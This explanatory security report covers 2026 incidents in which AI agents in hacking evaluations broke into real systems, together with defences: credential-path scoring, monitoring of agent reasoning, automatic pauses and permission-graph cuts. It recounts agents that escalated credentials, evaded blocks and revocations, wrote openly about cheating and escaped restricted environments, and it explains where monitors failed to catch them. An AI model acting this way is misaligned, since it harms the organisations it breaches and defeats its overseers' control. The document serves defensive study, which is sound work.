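| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port scan | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
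| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure | OpenAI found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's automated triage connected several signals | Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

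The two-property test would probably have raised an alert on 26 June, when agents turned the package server's shared credential into an administrator's. That was only a day before the port scan, after which responders identified the right evaluation and found the message board. Better detection would not have helped much, because the people who received the alert decided that the activity could continue.

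Hugging Face's experience is more favourable to path scoring. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models separate real security signals from daily noise. The correlation between signals exposed the intrusion. But the later timeline, as noze summarises it, admits that this correlation happened too slowly. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their severity or combined them in time.

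A system like NoDoze or RapSheet, which joins existing alerts into chains, might have connected the worker, the node and the VPN on the evening of 11 July. But that was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay was in the human response.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came closest of these signals to credential-switch detection, because it flagged unusual calls from the package server's accounts. But it was triggered by a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, not by the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. Less than three hours after the alert, agents in OpenAI's systems read 956 secrets from the company's secret store.

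OpenAI now uses a different kind of detector, in which language models monitor its agents' reasoning (the text a model writes while working out what to do). The company estimates that this system would have done much better in July, paging the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The estimate is plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote openly about cheating, recognised that the attack was outside their task, and showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. A monitor could have read the intention directly instead of inferring it from credentials. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened, and gives no false positive rate for this kind of test. The method also depends on models continuing to reason openly, and only the company running the agents can use it, because outsiders such as Hugging Face have no access to the reasoning.

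If the reconstruction above is right, path scoring at OpenAI would have given a similar amount of warning, starting on the evening of 9 July. The two methods would fail for different reasons, so a company that runs its own agents could reasonably use both.

### Accidental access by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into real systems at three organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

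Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% per run would have raised about 1,400 false alerts to find them. The one-in-23,500 rate comes from tests in which a model is told to attack something, so it probably overstates the risk in ordinary work.

The chains were also shorter than the one at Hugging Face. Claude got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and pages that required no login, so a path detector would have had few steps to score. In one incident, however, Claude clearly switched credentials. It published a malicious software package, a security company's scanner installed it, and Claude used the scanner's credentials to reach more of that company's systems. A path detector at that company would have had a good chance of catching this. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed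 anything.

### Attackers' agents with exposed secrets

Outside attackers use agents in a similar way, but on purpose. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who use ARTEX, a framework for running hacking agents, to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Such a secret lets its holder act as the application inside an organisation's cloud environment. The attackers' agents then used these secrets to take various further actions in the organisations they had compromised.

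Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that have used the framework to speed up work they were already doing.

The defender is in the same position as Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, with no harness log, no reasoning to read and a path that begins with a valid credential. If the application already has broad permissions, the attacker may never need another credential. The two-property test would then find neither property, and the defender would have to notice that a familiar application had started to behave differently.

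## Alerting, blocking and removing paths in advance

A path score is useful only if it leads to a response. The usual response to a human intruder, who may wait hours or weeks between hops, is to alert an analyst. An agent can make its next hop within seconds, so a company also has to decide what a detector may do without waiting for a person. The company can avoid some of these decisions by removing dangerous paths before any agent runs.

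### Four possible responses

| Response | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Minutes to hours | An analyst's time | Everything the agent does before someone acts |
| Pause and ask for approval | Almost none before the pause, then a wait for an answer | The task stops, perhaps overnight | A person approves a harmful call |
| Block the call | Usually seconds or less | The agent has to find another way | The agent finds another harmful way |
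| Revoke the credential | Seconds, or until the token expires if services don't check for revocation | Everything else that uses the credential stops | The agent uses another credential or data it has already copied |

Pausing and blocking prevent a harmful call only if the check runs before the call, as in Agent-Sentry. Approval also depends on people reading what they approve, and Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests.

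Events at OpenAI in July 2026 show that agents can get past both blocks and revocations. After the company rebuilt its package server, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but OpenAI records a successful connection about 35 hours later. A blocked call should therefore stay in the graph and raise the score of the steps that follow.

OpenAI had also revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July. Three days later, an agent rebuilt the message board using requests that needed no credential, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Revocation works only if the service rejects requests without a valid credential.

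The right response depends partly on how likely the alert is to be real. If a false alarm costs C and acting on a real alert prevents harm worth H, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the alert is real exceeds

C / (C + H).

Suppose stopping a misused workflow saves $20,000. If a mistaken pause costs $20, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above about 0.1%. If mistakenly revoking deploy-bot's token stops every deployment and costs $5,000, the probability must exceed 20%. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 workflows a day, about one alert in 1,050 was real, or 0.095%. At that rate, pausing on every alert would roughly break even, but revoking the shared token on every alert would cost far more than it saved.

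### A review that takes 30 minutes

Suppose the repair agent makes a call every five seconds. At 14:10:00 it reads the database administrator's token, which triggers an alert. Its next call opens the customer database, and each call after that copies 1,000 records.

| Response to the alert | Further calls | Records copied |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews it for 30 minutes, then stops the agent within 35 seconds | 367 | 366,000 |
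| The detector stops the agent within 35 seconds | 7 | 6,000 |
| The harness holds the next call until a check finishes | 0 | 0 |

Hiring more analysts would shorten the queue, but the agent could still make 12 calls during even a one-minute review. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Axios that security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

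### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has expected responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

The new rule reverses the default, since a severe alert that turned out to be correct would require a pause. On 27 June, on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after the port scan. It is unclear whether the port scan would have counted as severe. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert.

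The 30 minutes also start only when someone is paged. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so the total delay could approach an hour. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

On 11 July, Hugging Face's worker first exposed its secrets at 04:38, and agents posted the credentials to their message board at 05:04. A 30-minute review starting at the first exposure would have ended four minutes after the post, although pausing every run could still have stopped other agents from using the credentials. That evening, 80 minutes passed between the first VPN connection and the use of the connector account, which would have been enough time for such a review.

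OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer, faster way to carry out a decision to pause or stop a model's job. A central system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. Models' output also stops if the system itself fails. Stopping on failure is a sensible default for research, but a hospital or an online shop might not be able to accept an outage every time its monitoring fails.

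Automated review can also speed up the decision. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Some events need no review. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

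An automatic stop is much easier to justify at a boundary like this, which no legitimate task should cross, than for a rare login or a second attempt after a refusal. OpenAI's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

### Scoring an unfinished path

To stop a harmful path early, a detector has to score it after every step. Skynet can already do this in about a tenth of a second, but an early score is based on less evidence. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 workflows a day, and one of them takes the administrator's token and copies the customer database. The detector could act at any of four points.

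| Point at which the detector acts | Benign workflows a day that get this far | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries again after a refusal | 200 | None |
| It reads the administrator's token | 20 | It holds a credential it shouldn't have |
| It opens the database with the token | 2 | It has access to customers' data |
| It sends records outside the company | 0.1 | The data has left |

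Waiting for more steps before alerting reduces false alarms because fewer benign workflows match a longer sequence. But by the time the evidence is strongest, the harm is almost complete.

Hopper's two properties have the same limitation. A credential switch can appear before the path reaches anything new, but a log of successful logins shows new access only after it has happened. A check in the harness can act earlier because it has the tool, the target and often the credential before the call runs. It can therefore use the evidence in the third row while the harm is still at the level of the second row. The check doesn't work if a script makes the call outside the harness.

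The benign baseline also has to consist of unfinished paths. The approved checkout repair doesn't update production until its last call, so a detector trained only on completed repairs might flag it as incomplete before then. Comparing its first three steps with the first three steps of past repairs avoids this, and also avoids comparing a short path's total score with the totals of much longer ones.

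Early scores are most useful when an agent needs many attempts to do something harmful. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its restricted environment so that it could upload a proposed code change to a public GitHub repository. At one call every five seconds, that would be about 720 calls. OpenAI argues that monitoring single actions is no longer enough to track what a long-running model intends. A rising path score could have triggered closer monitoring and then a pause, well before the upload.

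### Heat-ray: removing the most useful connections

Defenders can also remove a path before anyone uses it. This requires an attack graph derived from permissions rather than from a record of past attacks. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a Microsoft system that looks for the few changes that would cut the most paths.

They were concerned with "identity snowball" attacks. An intruder takes over a machine, uses the identities of everyone logged in to it to take over the machines they administer, and repeats the process. In Heat-ray's graph, an edge means that whoever controls one node can control the next. There are four kinds:

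- from a machine to an account logged in to it;
- from an account to a group it belongs to;
- from an account to a machine it administers;
- from a group to a machine its members administer.

Removing an edge means changing a permission or stopping a particular login. With 4.5 million edges in the organisation they studied, nobody could review them all. Heat-ray works in rounds:

1. It samples nodes and finds the shortest paths to and from them. The benefit of removing an edge is the number of these paths that cross it. This helps it approximate a sparsest cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts.
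2. It proposes 900 changes. Some remove one edge, and others remove a whole set, such as all of a group's administrator rights.
3. An administrator accepts the changes that would still let people do their work and rejects others.
4. Heat-ray treats an accepted change as one whose cost is lower than its benefit, and a rejected change as the opposite. It uses these answers to estimate the cost of removing every other edge, then starts the next round.

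Dunagan and colleagues measured how far an intruder could spread from each of 1,000 randomly chosen machines. Before any changes, an intruder starting from 981 of them could have reached more than 1,000 other machines. The number of such starting points fell to 453 after one round of changes and to 41 after ten, a total reduction of 96%.

The first round needed only 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 made automated scripts safer. The ten rounds took less than three hours in total. Heat-ray made 9,000 proposals, and the reviewers accepted 1,745 of them.

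Simpler rules did worse. One combination removed administrator rights from groups with many members and machines and limited every powerful account to logging in to a single machine, but more than 240 of the 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. The number of connections a node has is a poor predictor of how many longer paths run through it.

These results come from removing edges in one organisation's graph, not from observing fewer attacks. Dunagan and colleagues decided which changes were practical using guidelines based on their work with administrators. Like MulVAL, Heat-ray would miss the password left in a script in the payroll break-in.

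The safer scripts are an early example of a credential made for one task. A few scripted tasks had used highly privileged accounts to log in to machines, which exposed those accounts on each machine. The safer scripts use the privileged account remotely to create a temporary administrator account on each machine, run the task under the temporary account and then delete that account. Changing one script took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

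### Maps that include agents

BloodHound, a tool that both defenders and intruders use, maps routes to administrator rights. It collects logins, group memberships and permissions from a Windows network's directory, then searches for short paths to the network's most powerful accounts. Heat-ray aims to protect more than a few valuable machines, because Dunagan and colleagues argue that losing a large number of ordinary desktops would also be unacceptable.

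SpecterOps (2025), the company that makes BloodHound, states that nonhuman identities now outnumber human ones, so a map limited to employees would leave out most identities. Since 2025, BloodHound's OpenGraph feature has let users add other kinds of nodes and edges, which could include agents, tools and tokens.

As in Heat-ray, the best place to cut is where many routes meet. Suppose 50 developers' agents share a role that can read 21 tokens from the secret store, and each token opens three different systems. The map then contains 50 × 21 × 3 = 3,150 routes from an agent to a system. If repairs need only deploy-bot's token, removing the other 20 from the role leaves 150 routes. Removing one agent from the role would cut only 63 routes.

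A map for agents also needs edges that show who can influence an agent. Anyone who can write in a ticket might be able to direct the agent that reads it, so a route to production could start with a customer who has no account on the company's systems. Such an edge gives an attacker only a chance of control, unlike an administrator's right over a machine. The cautious approach is to map every source of untrusted text the agent can read, but that might produce too many routes to review unless the company ranked them.

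The map should describe roles and the permissions they can obtain, not each container or token that exists during a scan. Otherwise it could miss a ten-minute token that is created and expires between weekly scans.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, a permission map could have shown that the connector account had administrator rights over several clusters before any agent used them, but it would not have shown the unknown flaws in the software that processed datasets. Rapid7, a security company, recommends that workers that run such software have few privileges and no broad access to cloud credentials or cluster tokens. These restrictions would limit what an intruder gains even from an unknown flaw.

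OpenAI is similarly removing outbound access across its research clusters and adding separate controls around the restricted environment and the cluster that contains it. The aim is to leave few paths outward for an agent that breaks out of either one.

### Narrow credentials versus detection

McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, argues that limiting credentials in advance matters more than detecting their misuse. An agent with a valid key can look normal until a dangerous sequence appears, and by then it may already have used the key. McDaniel cites an attack campaign in which 44% of the compromised machines held more than ten secrets. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but the timing example supports the argument.

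Where many users have highly privileged access, Ho and colleagues similarly expect better permissions to improve security more than any detection strategy, including their own.

They reply that better permissions don't remove every path. They simulated 326 successful attacks even with Dropbox's tight permissions. Heat-ray's last 41 starting points similarly remained because administrators have to log in somewhere. The repair agent also has to be able to change checkout, so narrow credentials can't stop a hijacked repair.

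Narrow credentials make the remaining attacks easier to detect. Ho and colleagues simulated intruders starting from 50 employees' computers. From 37 of them, the intruder either had no path to a high-value server or had to make at least one rare login, probably in part because permissions were tight. From the other 13, the intruder could reach a high-value server without a rare login.

Limiting each of an agent's tokens to one service can make misuse much easier to distinguish from routine work. If deploy-bot's token works on every service, a change to payments looks like any other deployment. With single-service tokens, the agent has to obtain a payments token first. The token service can record that request, and the detector can compare the credential switch with the delegation. This helps only if the token service doesn't automatically issue the payments token to anyone who asks.

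A company can also plant decoy credentials, or honeytokens, which McDaniel recommends as tripwires. No approved task needs a honeytoken, so any attempt to use one is suspicious even without a baseline. An agent searching for a working token might try one without intending harm, but it would still have exceeded its delegation.

Narrow credentials reduce the cost of a mistaken revocation, so a company can act on weaker evidence. Suppose a token works only on checkout, for one task. Revoking it by mistake costs $20 because the agent has to restart, and revoking it during an attack prevents $2,000 of damage. Revoking it is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 1%, compared with 20% for the token that every deployment shares.
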